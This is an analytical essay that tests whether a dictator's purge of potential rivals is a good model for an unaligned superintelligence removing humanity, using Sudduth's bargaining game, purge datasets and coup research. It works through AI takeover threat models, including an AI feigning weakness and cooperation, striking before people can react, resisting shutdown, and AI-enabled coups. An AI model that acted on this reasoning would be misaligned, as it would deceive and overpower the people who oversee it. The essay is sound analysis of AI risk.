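# Where the comparison between a purging dictator and an unaligned superintelligence breaks down

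## What the comparison with a purging dictator claims

A purge is the forced removal of potential rivals from positions of power, by dismissal, prison, exile or death. Rulers often purge people for what they could do, without evidence that they have done anything. In 961 Emperor Taizu, the founder of China's Song dynasty, invited the commanders of his palace army to drink with him. Taizu had been a general until a year earlier, when his own troops put him on the throne by draping a yellow robe, the emperor's colour, over his shoulders. The commanders swore that they had no ambition to become emperor. Taizu answered that their soldiers might want it for them, and that a man can hardly refuse the robe once it is on his back. The next day the commanders pleaded illness and resigned, and Taizu compensated them with wealth and provincial posts. Historians doubt parts of the banquet story, which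 later chroniclers may have embellished, but the commanders did lose the palace army, and nobody had charged them with a plot.

Some writers on AI safety expect an unaligned superintelligence to treat humanity in much the same way, with a deadlier result. People could shut such a system down or build another one to compete with it. Either ability would make them potential rivals, a term that here covers anyone who could remove the ruler or the AI, now or later, whether or not they intend to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have made the best-known case for this view. The comparison with a dictator makes their argument easy to grasp, but it also brings in features of a dictator's situation that an AI may not share, such as supporters to keep happy, an army that fights worse without its officers, informers who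 lie, and old age.

### What an unaligned superintelligence is, and why it would hold on to control

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Nobody has built one. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, includes economic and military capacities in its definition as well as scientific ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

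An unaligned system's goals give little or no weight to human welfare, though the system need not be hostile. Developers shape today's systems largely by rewarding the behaviour they like, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Good conduct in training is therefore weak evidence of what a system will pursue once it has other options.

MIRI uses the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill to explain why almost any goal gives such a system a reason to stay in control. The AI treats a wall or a person in the way as an obstacle and plans around it. A person with an off switch is also an obstacle, because the AI can't move the ball once it is off, and so is a programmer who wants to change its goal, because the changed AI would no longer try to move the ball. Electricity, computing power and influence over people all help the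 AI succeed. These parts of the plan would stay the same with almost any other goal. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of systems with unrelated final goals to arrive at the same intermediate ones, including control over their surroundings.

The argument does not depend on a survival instinct. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, without any ill will toward them. The argument does not depend on consciousness either, since a system can carry out a complicated strategy whether or not it experiences anything.

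It is uncertain how much of this will hold for real systems. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least 50% likely to emerge by 2043.

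### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its historical dress, the argument runs as follows.

1. The ruler needs power to get what it wants.
2. Certain others could take that power away.
3. The ruler cannot trust their promises not to do so.
4. Removing them costs the ruler less than living with the risk.
5. So the ruler removes them, guilty or not.

A dictator who falls often loses his fortune, his freedom or his life, so few people would dispute that he needs power. The claim that an AI needs power depends on instrumental convergence, which is uncertain, as just described.

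It is less obvious who could take power from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues consider it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug, since the system could spread copies of itself or persuade someone to leave it running. They think people can stop it only before it reaches superintelligence. People are therefore a direct danger to an AI until that point, and afterward they could still be dangerous through something they build.

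Taizu's commanders may have sworn their oath sincerely, but he still could not rely on it, because a mutiny could change what they wanted or leave them no choice. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can guarantee that it will keep its part. Humanity is worse placed than the commanders were, because nobody can make a promise on behalf of eight billion people, and a government that keeps its word may be replaced by one that does not. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma in which people and AI might each have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. They also mention that a possible benefit of advanced AI is helping countries make binding commitments to each other. If similar arrangements could bind people and an AI, the third premise would be much weaker.

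The fourth premise is a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that a potential rival one day overthrows the ruler, *L* what the ruler would then lose, and *C* the full cost of removing that person. Removal pays when

*C* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose a ruler values his position at 100 and sees a 2 percent chance that a certain general will take it. He will accept a loss of up to 2 to remove the general. Evidence of a plot matters only because it raises that probability. When the potential loss is very large, even a small probability is enough to motivate a purge, so innocent people can be purged. A real ruler must also consider the risk that the purge itself provokes a coup, which formal models of purges include.

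This inequality compares removal only with doing nothing, but a ruler can also guard against overthrow. If guarding takes resources worth *G* and lowers the chance of overthrow to *q*, then removal also has to beat an expected loss of *G* + *q* × *L*. Much of the disagreement about AI is about this third option.

### People as the builders of a rival AI

A rival AI is another AI strong enough to contest the first one's control, whether or not it has been built yet. People often summarise Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that humans are dangerous to a superintelligence mainly because they could build a rival to it. Their own wording supports this summary, with a qualification.

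Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writes that humanity alone "might not stand a chance against a superintelligence", but that the next superintelligence humanity builds "could in principle be a problem". According to MIRI, people could, "if nothing else", threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. The rival AI is therefore the main threat that people pose, but not the main reason these authors expect people to die. MIRI lists competition for control beside two other reasons. People live on air, sunlight, water and food that an AI could put to other uses, and the waste heat and by-products of very rapid construction could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In *But why would the AI kill us?* the rival AI comes second, after the demand for energy, as an additional reason for an outcome Soares already considers settled. *Its Favorite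 Things*, the online supplement to the fifth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes different reasons, namely that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

Deaths from a shortage of sunlight or from waste heat would be side effects of an AI's activities rather than a purge. In MIRI's comparison, a builder clears crabgrass from a site without being afraid of it. Even if an AI had no dictator-like motive to remove people, its other activities would be just as dangerous.

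Soares argues that a superintelligence would find it easier to remove humanity than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever superintelligence people built next. He adds in a footnote that removing humanity would also be easier than running a monitoring system that could catch people trying to evade it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disputed this in a reply under the post. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. In the terms used above, his estimates put both *G* and *q* close to zero. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover (an AI seizing effectively all power from humans) would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 percent than to 99, partly because a weak AI might find it hard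 to make itself safe from people without killing them.

Soares and Christiano are partly talking about different systems. Soares is describing an AI that is completely indifferent to people, so saving even a tiny amount of resources is reason enough not to spare them. Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care a tiny amount one way or the other, and a tiny preference is enough to decide the matter when sparing people takes so few resources. Soares did not try to settle in the post whether an AI would care at all. He also expects a single AI to win quickly, while Christiano gives more weight to drawn-out conflict between AIs.

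Greater strength does not by itself give an AI more reason to kill people or to spare them. As an AI grows stronger, people become less dangerous to it and easier to guard against, but also easier to kill. Both options take less effort, so the remaining consideration is what the AI would lose if people died.

### Who stands for whom

The comparison needs a counterpart for each part of a dictatorship, and some are easier to find than others.

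| In a dictatorship | In the AI case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | The unaligned superintelligence | Well, as far as the need for power goes |
| The inner circle, whose offices would let them stage a coup | The few people with direct access to the system, and any other AIs it works with | Poorly; most people are nowhere near this position |
| The soldiers and police | Machines and software, and human workers for as long as the AI needs them | Changes over time |
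| The population | Most of humanity | Partly; an AI may not need its labour |
| The foreign enemy | A rival AI, or a state or company able to build one | Fairly well |

The poor fit in the second row matters most, because purges happen in the inner circle. In *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, Matthews defines a purge as the removal of a dictator's enemies from positions of influence within the regime, so its victims are insiders. Dictators deal with outsiders in other ways. They police and placate the population, and they deter foreign enemies or go to war with them.

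Most people would be outsiders to an AI. The engineers who can retrain the system or switch it off, and the operators of the data centres it runs on, would better fit the definition of a purge's victims, but they are a small group. For everyone else, a preventive war is probably a closer parallel than a purge, because it is an attack on a foreign power over what that power might become.

Even as outsiders, some people are more dangerous than others. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and rare skills, and a rice farmer has none of these. The rival-AI argument therefore applies first to chipmakers, AI researchers and the governments behind them. It extends to the farmer only if the AI cannot easily tell dangerous people from harmless ones, or if any surviving society would eventually train new engineers.

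### What a precedent can establish

Arguments from history are common in this field. A 2026 catalogue pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases where something similar has already happened, including Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and the rise of the Janissaries, slave soldiers who came to dictate policy to the Ottoman sultans. Such a collection can show that a mechanism exists, since small forces have taken over large states and guards have turned on the rulers who paid them. But its author chose cases where this happened and left out guards who served quietly for a generation, so it can't show how often it happens. It also leaves open whether the same mechanism would work with an AI, which isn't paid, whereas the Janissaries mutinied over pay and conditions.

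In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) accepts that historical analogies are informative but warns of mistaken parallels, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. MIRI uses analogies to chess programs and horses, but also lists overreliance on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI.

The purges under Stalin and Taizu show that rulers sometimes act on all five premises. An AI would also act on them only if each one holds for an AI. A difference between a dictator and an AI therefore matters if it changes whether a premise holds.

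### The wish to remove, the ability, and the choice to kill

A purge that ends in executions combines a wish to be rid of potential rivals, the ability to remove them, and a decision to kill them when some other treatment was possible. According to Matthews, a dictator first chooses whether to demote someone or expel them from the regime and, if he expels them, then decides whether to leave them in obscurity or impose exile, prison or death. Taizu had the wish and the ability but let his commanders live. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed III, who feared his brothers as possible claimants, had all nineteen of them killed when he came to the throne in 1595.

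Critics dispute different parts of the case about AI. Kraus doubts that a superintelligence would be able to carry out a purge, because intelligence is not the same as power and there could by then be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might resist it. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* argues that a superintelligence could use other means, such as containing people or limiting particular human abilities, just as people answer many threats with fences, vaccines and treaties. MIRI also considers motive and ability separately, and concludes that a superintelligence would have both.

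A difference between a dictator and an AI can therefore make the AI more or less likely to kill potential rivals, or it can change who the targets are, when the AI would act, and what removing them would involve. The same difference can also have opposing effects. For example, great strength makes an AI more able to kill people but gives it less reason to fear them, so whether it makes killing more likely depends on which effect is larger.

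A dictator can often make a general harmless by demoting him, because the general's power comes from his office. A superintelligence couldn't do the same to people, because they are mostly outsiders and hold no post it could take away. Their power to build a rival AI comes from chips, factories, electricity and knowledge, none of which the AI gave them. It would have to take away the equipment and keep people from replacing it, or else remove the people.

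## When removing rivals pays: a model of purges and what it predicts for an AI

The inequality *C* < *p* × *L* leaves out how potential rivals respond when a ruler tries to remove them. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new army chief, and within 17 hours the army had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. This was a counter-coup, which the targets of a purge launch before it can weaken them. The stronger a ruler's generals are, the more reason he has to remove them and the more likely they are to overthrow him when he tries.

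The political scientist Jun Sudduth built a mathematical model of this problem in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016). The model predicts that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. Many earlier scholars had concluded that dictators purge most when the threat of a coup is high.

### A game in two periods

The game has two players, a dictator and an elite. The elite is a single player that stands for all the officers and officials who could use armed force against the dictator. The two players compete for the country's resources, which have a total value of 1. The outcome depends on five quantities.

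- *p*₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed now.
- *p*₂ is the chance that a coup would succeed later if the dictator did nothing to weaken the elite.
- *c* measures how far the dictator goes in removing people. It cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*), so *c* = 1 halves it.
- *k* is the cost of the purge to the dictator, which is the same however far he goes.
- *π* is the value of what the winner of a fight gets. It is less than 1 because fighting destroys part of the prize. The loser gets nothing.

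In the first period the dictator chooses *c*, and the elite either launches a coup or waits. If it waits, the purge takes effect. The purge is delayed because dismissed officers still have followers for a while, as Musharraf did, and their replacements need time to take control. In the second period the dictator offers the elite a share of the resources, and the elite accepts or fights. Both sides know all the numbers.

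Solving the game starts with the last move. An elite that fights in the second period wins *π* with probability *p*₂/(1 + *c*), so fighting is worth *π* × *p*₂/(1 + *c*) to it. The dictator offers exactly this much, because the elite then can't do better by fighting and he avoids a fight that would destroy part of the prize. He needs to offer less if he has gone further with the purge.

In the first period the elite can see this smaller offer coming. A coup now is worth *π* × *p*₁, and waiting is worth *π* × *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The elite will wait if its chance after the purge is at least as good as its chance today, which means that

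*c* ≤ *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

The dictator goes exactly as far as this limit, where the elite's later chance has fallen to *p*₁. He then has to offer only *π* × *p*₁, when without a purge he would have had to offer *π* × *p*₂. The purge pays if it costs no more than the difference:

*k* ≤ *π*(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

Suppose that *π* = 0.8, *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.4. A dictator who does nothing will later have to give the elite 0.32, which leaves him 0.68. If he purges as far as *c* = 3, he cuts the elite's later chance of winning from 40 percent to 10 percent. He then gives the elite 0.08 and keeps 0.92, less the cost of the purge, *k*, so the purge is worth carrying out if *k* is at most 0.24. If he went as far as *c* = 4, the elite's later chance would fall to 8 percent, and it would do better to fight at once with a 10 percent chance. His expected outcome would then drop from 0.92 to 0.72, before subtracting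 *k*.

An elite that is only temporarily weak will tolerate a purge. Officers whose coup has a 10 percent chance of succeeding today, and who expect a 40 percent chance later, would rather lose some colleagues than attempt it now. The dictator knows their chances will improve, so he purges them before that happens. If their chance were 40 percent in both periods, any purge would make waiting worse for them than attempting a coup, so he would leave them alone. If their chance were higher now than later, they would attempt a coup whatever he did, and a purge would only waste *k*.

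Taizu's banquet fits this pattern. He removed his commanders about a year after taking power, when everyone had just seen how much of the army supported him.

### Humanity in the place of the elite

Sudduth wrote about generals and ministers. The application to AI below is not hers, and its probabilities are invented to illustrate the formulas. The AI stands in for the dictator and humanity for the elite. *p*₁ is people's present chance of stopping the AI, for example by shutting it down or retraining it. *p*₂ is their later chance, including the chance that they build a rival AI that defeats it. *k* is everything the AI loses by weakening people. In every row below, *π* is 0.8.

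| Situation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Furthest purge people would tolerate (*c*) | Highest *k* worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator in the example above | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.24 |
| People are weak now but could build a rival AI | 0.001 | 0.4 | 399 | 0.32 |
| People are weak now and slightly stronger later | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.007 |
| People are weak now and stay weak | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
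| People are strong now and stay strong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People are strong now but weak later | 0.4 | 0.001 | People act first | None |

The second row is the situation that worries Soares. People have almost no chance against the AI today, but they could recover by building something equally powerful. The AI could use elimination to cut their later chance of winning to a four-hundredth of what it would have been, and they would still gain nothing by fighting now. Even if it went further and provoked an uprising, people would win one time in a thousand, and the AI's main loss would be the damage from the fighting.

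In the fourth row, people are as weak relative to the AI today as they are in the second, but a purge gains nothing. Leaving them alone would require the AI to give up only 0.0008 of the resources, so even removing them completely could save no more than that. The results differ because people in the second row will recover. In this model, a strong ruler has no reason to purge the weak unless it expects them to become stronger.

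The argument about rival AIs is therefore a claim about *p*₂. It requires that a second superintelligence could beat the first, not just that people could build one, and the first would have had extra time to improve itself and gather resources. If the first AI's lead grows faster than people can close it, *p*₂ stays close to *p*₁ and the motive for a purge almost disappears. If a new system could catch up quickly, for example because its builders had found a better method, *p*₂ could be high even if people had no chance on their own.

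In the third row, the purge is worth carrying out only if the ruler loses less than 0.007 by doing it, which would rule it out for almost any dictator. A superintelligence might lose much less by weakening people, so a small gain may still be enough. The fourth row does not mean that people are safe, because the model covers only the motive of removing potential rivals. It leaves out the other dangers that MIRI describes, such as an AI using up the resources people live on.

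The last row describes an AI that people can still stop but soon won't be able to. Rendall and colleagues think a system is in this position before it reaches superintelligence. Here people have a reason to act first, and the AI gains nothing by provoking them. In Sudduth's game they would act, because both sides know all the numbers. Real people might not know how strong the AI was or how soon it would overtake them, so the AI would have a reason to appear weak and cooperative.

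### What happened in 111 dictatorships

To test her theory, Sudduth used news reports to find out when 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries purged their security forces between 1969 and 2003. She counted only removals that looked political, such as the dismissal of a popular general or of an officer suspected of a plot. Purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years (a leader-year is one leader's time in office during one calendar year).

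Nobody can observe *p*₁ directly, so Sudduth took a leader's rise to power by coup as a sign that the elite was weak. A successful coup shows that many armed people support the new ruler, so anyone thinking of another coup will expect few others to join. This effect fades as loyalties change and the old coup becomes a poor guide to who supports whom.

The data fit this reasoning. Sudduth's estimates imply that in their first year, leaders who took power by coup had about a third of other leaders' odds of being overthrown in a coup, and about three times the odds of carrying out a purge. Their lower coup risk was statistically clear for roughly the first three years, and their higher rate of purges for roughly the first six. Other leaders were least likely to purge at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

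Revenge on people who had opposed the coup could explain why new rulers purged, so Sudduth left out the punishment of officers who had fought against it. The result also held when she left out purges of people close to the old government. She also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the country's usual level. When the risk was unusually low, purges were more common and reached higher-ranking officers.

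Some of the officers these leaders removed had helped them take power. Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three officers who had plotted the coup with him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup of his own. Other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's supporters fought back and executed plotters including el Atta.

These results are good evidence that dictators take advantage of their rivals' weakness, but weaker evidence that they do so because they expect those rivals to recover. Sudduth showed that the risk of a coup rose again after the first years, which a dictator could have foreseen, but she did not measure what any ruler expected. A dictator might also have purged early simply because he could. The application to AI depends on whether the expectation of recovery motivates purges, because a superintelligence would find people weak at almost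 any time.

### Evidence that purges are dangerous

In Sudduth's game a well-judged purge never leads to a coup, because the dictator knows exactly how much the elite will tolerate. Real dictators sometimes misjudge this. Besides Sharif, she mentions President Milton Obote of Uganda, who tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and lost power to him in 1971. In July 2023 President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later.

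Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that purges generally increase the risk of a coup. They studied 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004 and 134 coups. They argue that when members of the ruling group see colleagues go to prison or die for reasons they cannot predict, they fear they may be next, and a coup becomes their best protection.

The statistical support for this is fairly weak. In most of their models, the effect of purges is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. When they compared coups with purges from the year before, to make sure the purge came first, the effect was not significant, though it was marginally significant for purges two and three years earlier. Their evidence that elected legislatures protect dictators from coups is much stronger.

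The two studies also counted different things. As Matthews explains, scholars disagree about whether a purge must end in prison or death, or can also be a dismissal or demotion. Sudduth counted dismissals. Bove and Rivera used a dataset that records only jailings and executions, including those of opponents outside the regime. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a newer dataset, points out that this mixes purges with ordinary repression.

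A later study makes it harder to explain the conflict by definitions alone. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) measured the share of the cabinet that each of 402 autocratic leaders dismissed every year between 1967 and 2020, violently or not. As this share rose from its lowest to its highest value, the leader's estimated chance of losing office within a year rose from 6.5 to about 23.5 percent, and coup attempts became more common. Leaders who moved ministers to other posts stayed in office longer, probably because a minister who expects another job has less reason to rebel and a new post cuts him off from his old followers.

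Baturo and Olar found that dismissals did no harm in only one situation, after a failed coup. Sudduth's theory would predict this, since a failed coup shows other officers that the ruler is hard to overthrow. New Books Network's summary of Edward Goldring's *Purges* (2026) describes a similar pattern over a ruler's career, in which purges help dictators consolidate power early on but weaken those who have ruled for a long time.

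Purges that dictators survive can make them safer. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that a successful attempt to remove a leader is nearly 13 percent less likely if the leader has purged the military within the past three years. She explains that officers who see a purge meet no resistance become less willing to challenge the ruler. Her main example is Xi Jinping, who has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission since 2022. The most senior, Zhang Youxia, had been considered a close ally. Xi's reasons are unclear, but Sudduth notes that a respected general who stays in a powerful post long enough can become a threat without showing any disloyalty.

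These studies suggest that a purge is fairly safe when the targets can't fight back, but dangerous when repeated. Much of the danger comes from people the ruler has not yet purged. A purge of a few officers may frighten many others into joining a coup, which raises *p*₁. Sudduth's game can't show this effect because its elite is a single player.

An AI could face the same problem. If it acted against chipmakers and AI researchers, everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and governments that had been ignoring the AI might unite against it. This risk would deter an AI that people could still defeat, but it would deter a superintelligence much less. If people have a one in a thousand chance of defeating it, even a tenfold increase only raises their chance to one in a hundred.

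### Where an AI would not fit the game

Sudduth's theory is mostly about dismissals and demotions. She sets mass killing aside because it is very rare and because a ruler can organize it only once he completely controls the secret police or a similar force. *Purging Militaries* supports her on how often purges turn violent. Its dataset covers 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005 and separates those that involved arrest, prison or death from the rest. Most of the leaders never carried out a violent purge, but a few did so often.

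Violent purges were much more common among military and rebel leaders who stayed in power for more than ten years. *Purging Militaries* offers two explanations. Leaders may need to consolidate power before they can use violence against their own officers, or those who last may be the ones who were capable of it from the start. If the first explanation is right, security makes a ruler more able to kill his rivals while giving him less to fear from them. An AI with complete control would be in a similar position.

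None of this shows that an AI would kill people. In the game, *c* stands for anything that lowers the other side's later chance, and the formulas give the same answer whether the ruler does this by dismissal, exile or death. For an AI, taking away people's advanced chips would count as a purge if it reduced their chance of building a rival. The game also doesn't specify which people an AI would target. Goldring and Matthews (2023) argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that dictators who come to power by coup choose their victims according to what they stand to gain and lose. For an AI, the same reasoning would again point first to the people able to build a rival.

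The assumption that a purge takes time to work is more important for an AI than for a dictator. The delay gives the elite a chance to respond, and it protects a strong elite completely. If people have a 40 percent chance of stopping the AI both now and later, the AI in Sudduth's game leaves them alone. But if it could disable their means of resistance before they noticed, *p*₁ would no longer deter it, and a purge would be worth up to 0.32 to it. Being strong would protect people only if they could also react in time.

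The game also assumes that the two sides can bargain over shares. A dictator can give generals money, posts and houses, and they can accept. It is less clear how an AI would bargain with humanity, because of the commitment problem. Also, if an AI could keep people in check with less than a trillionth of its resources, as Christiano estimates, it would have no reason to give them a third of everything in return for peace. In terms of the game, it could raise *c* using almost none of its resources.

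If bargaining fails, the AI has more to gain from a purge. When people are weak now but will have a 40 percent chance of winning a fight later, leaving them alone is worth 0.68 to the AI if the two sides can make a deal. Without a deal, leaving them alone leads to a fight that the AI wins 60 percent of the time, which is worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a purge would give the AI unchallenged control of everything, which is worth 1, it would give up as much as 0.52 to carry out the purge when no deal is possible, compared with 0.32 when one is.

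### What an AI would lose with its power

Sudduth gives the loser of a fight a payoff of zero. This is a simplification for dictators, because some live out their lives in comfortable exile while others go to prison or die. A dictator who loses office can also still keep other things he cares about, such as his family and his money.

For an AI, losing power would probably mean shutdown or retraining. Both are worth close to nothing by the standard of its present goal, as with MIRI's ball-moving AI. A payoff of zero for losing power therefore fits an unaligned AI better than it fits many dictators. Zero would be too low if people stored the system and might run it again, or if its replacement happened to pursue some of the same goals.

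People could also try to raise this payoff by promising an AI some of what it wanted if it gave up power. In Sudduth's game as it stands, a modest promise of this kind would not affect whether the dictator purges, because he buys the elite off, no fight takes place, and he never receives the loser's payoff. The promise starts to matter once bargaining can fail. Suppose, in the example just given, that a defeated AI would still receive something worth 0.4 to it. The prospect of a fight is then worth 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the highest cost the AI would accept for a purge falls from 0.52 to 0.36.

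Such a promise would be hard to make believable, because people would have to keep it for a system that had just fought them and could no longer enforce it. But the calculation shows that the AI's motive depends partly on how people would treat it if it lost. An AI that expects deletion in any case has the most reason to prevent a challenge.

The comparison also depends on the AI's goal. Sudduth counts every share of the prize equally, so half of the resources is worth half as much as all of them. An AI that wants to build as many factories as possible might value resources this way. An AI whose goal needs few resources would lose little by sharing the world with people, and if it trusted a deal, it would have little to gain from a purge. But it would still lose almost everything if it were shut down, so if it did not trust any deal, it might accept heavy losses to rule out a shutdown.

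### Which quantities the differences change

Each difference between a dictator and an AI changes at least one term in *k* ≤ *π*(*p*₂ − *p*₁). An AI has no coalition or human enforcers. This mainly lowers *p*₁, because nobody inside the regime can turn on the ruler, but it also lowers *k*, because the ruler does not have to pay or persuade anyone to carry out the purge. For a dictator, *k* includes the loss of military competence. An AI instead loses human labour. That loss is large during the dependent period, while the AI still needs human work to keep itself running, and shrinks afterward.

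Better surveillance can keep *p*₂ low without a purge if the AI can use it to find and stop every attempt to build a rival. It can also lower *k* by showing the AI whom to target, so its overall effect is not obvious. A ruler that does not age has a longer future to protect, and over that time a small yearly chance of defeat adds up to a larger *p*₂. Killing people and disarming them both raise *c*, but they differ in what the AI loses by doing them and in how easily people could later recover the ability to challenge it.

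## Ruling without a coalition or human enforcers

A dictator cannot arrest a general on his own. He needs soldiers to make the arrest, an officer to send them, a jailer, and other generals who will let it happen. Some of these people are enforcers, who carry out his orders. Others belong to his coalition, the people whose support he must keep to stay in power. A superintelligence that ran its own machines might need neither. A dictator's supporters are the reason for most purges and also the main limit on them, so this difference has two opposite effects.

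### Why dictators need supporters

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the best-known theory of political support in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their terms, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few hundred officers, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

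Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on staying in power. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them up to $100,000. If he needs a million, he can give each only $100, so he would do better to spend the money on roads and schools that all of them use. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to buy loyalty with private rewards.

Rulers often don't need to pay the full amount. A supporter who defects to a challenger can't be sure of keeping his place, because the challenger may choose other people once in power. If the challenger picked his 1,000 supporters at random from a selectorate of 100,000, the defector would have a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 reward, worth $1,000 on average. The ruler can keep him loyal by paying slightly more than that, plus enough to match any bribe the challenger offers at the start. A ruler is therefore safest when his supporters are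 few and easy to replace.

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), explains why these supporters are nevertheless dangerous. No court or police force can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies, so the allies can hold him to it only by threatening to overthrow him. By Svolik's count, regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth.

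Svolik also describes how a dictator can escape this threat by taking more power than the deal allows in small steps. His allies see only part of what he is doing, and no single step seems worth the risk of a coup. If he gets far enough, they can no longer remove him. Stalin had reached this point by the late 1930s, when he executed members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, without provoking a revolt.

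### How supporters and enforcers limit a purge

Until a dictator is that secure, members of his coalition who think they may be next can strike first. On 26 July 1794 Maximilien Robespierre, the most prominent figure in France's revolutionary government, told the National Convention that some of its members were traitors. He refused to name them, which gave many deputies reason to fear he meant them. The next day they shouted him down and voted to arrest him, and he was guillotined the day after.

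Enforcers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and announced that they had taken power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building in Moscow, with thousands of people outside. The plotters planned for Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, to storm the building early on 21 August and seize him. Although the plotters formally controlled the army and the KGB, the unit's officers refused. Accounts differ about who refused first, and some army commanders were also wavering. The attack never took place, the army began to leave Moscow that morning, and the coup had collapsed by the end of the day.

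Refusals like this are uncommon, partly because each soldier has to guess what the others will do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. A soldier who believes them sees no point in resisting, even if most of his comrades also secretly oppose the coup. Similarly, a soldier ordered to kill will probably obey if he expects everyone else to, since refusing alone would save nobody and might get him killed.

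Enforcers may also take part in a purge willingly. The Soviet secret police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and many of its local offices asked Moscow for permission to exceed their quotas. Human enforcers are therefore unreliable protection for a dictator's victims. But a dictator can't be certain that his enforcers will obey an order to purge, and this uncertainty can deter him from giving it.

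### Machines in place of supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free a human ruler from this dependence. The report notes that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants to run the government and workers to run the economy. AI systems that surpassed human experts, together with robots that could do physical work, could replace all of these people. A head of state who made such systems loyal to him alone could order a coup that no human army would carry out. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective, because machines could do the strikers' work.

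Davidson says that a military government in Ghana eventually handed back power because so many people outside the army were unwilling to cooperate with it. A ruler with an AI workforce would not face this kind of resistance. Human supporters also limit what a leader can do openly, because he has to offer them a cause they can defend, which an AI workforce might not need.

Davidson thinks 10 percent of a country's military systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis, so the ruler would not have to replace the whole army. The people who had helped him would then be in danger, because he could replace his closest allies with machines too.

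Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government AI systems obey the law. It recommends training them to refuse illegal orders, buying them from several suppliers, and making sure that no one person commands enough of them to stage a coup. These measures would recreate some of the resistance that human enforcers can offer.

A human ruler with an AI army would still depend on the AI. Davidson and his co-authors write that if the AI systems were secretly misaligned, a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. An AI that ruled on its own behalf would have less of this problem, because the ruler and its enforcers could be the same system.

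### What the change means for insiders and outsiders

If an AI really had no coalition, it would have no inner circle to purge. Most of the danger that Svolik measured would be gone, and so would the fear that leads a dictator to remove popular generals. But this would make little difference to most people, who would be outsiders either way and could still build a rival AI.

The loss of human enforcers would matter much more to outsiders. Suppose a dictator values his position at 100 and thinks a group of outsiders has a 1 percent chance of overthrowing him one day. Removing them would be worth 1 to him. If there is also a 3 percent chance that his soldiers will refuse and he will fall as a result, giving the order would lose him 3 on average, so he leaves the group alone. An AI with no human soldiers would not face the risk of mutiny, though it might still lose something else by killing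 people, such as their labour.

Svolik also argues that a dictator who relies on soldiers to put down unrest gives them more weapons and influence, which they can later use against him. Some dictators therefore have a reason to keep the army out of politics, even if the population is restless. An AI would not face this choice if the machines it used had no aims apart from its own.

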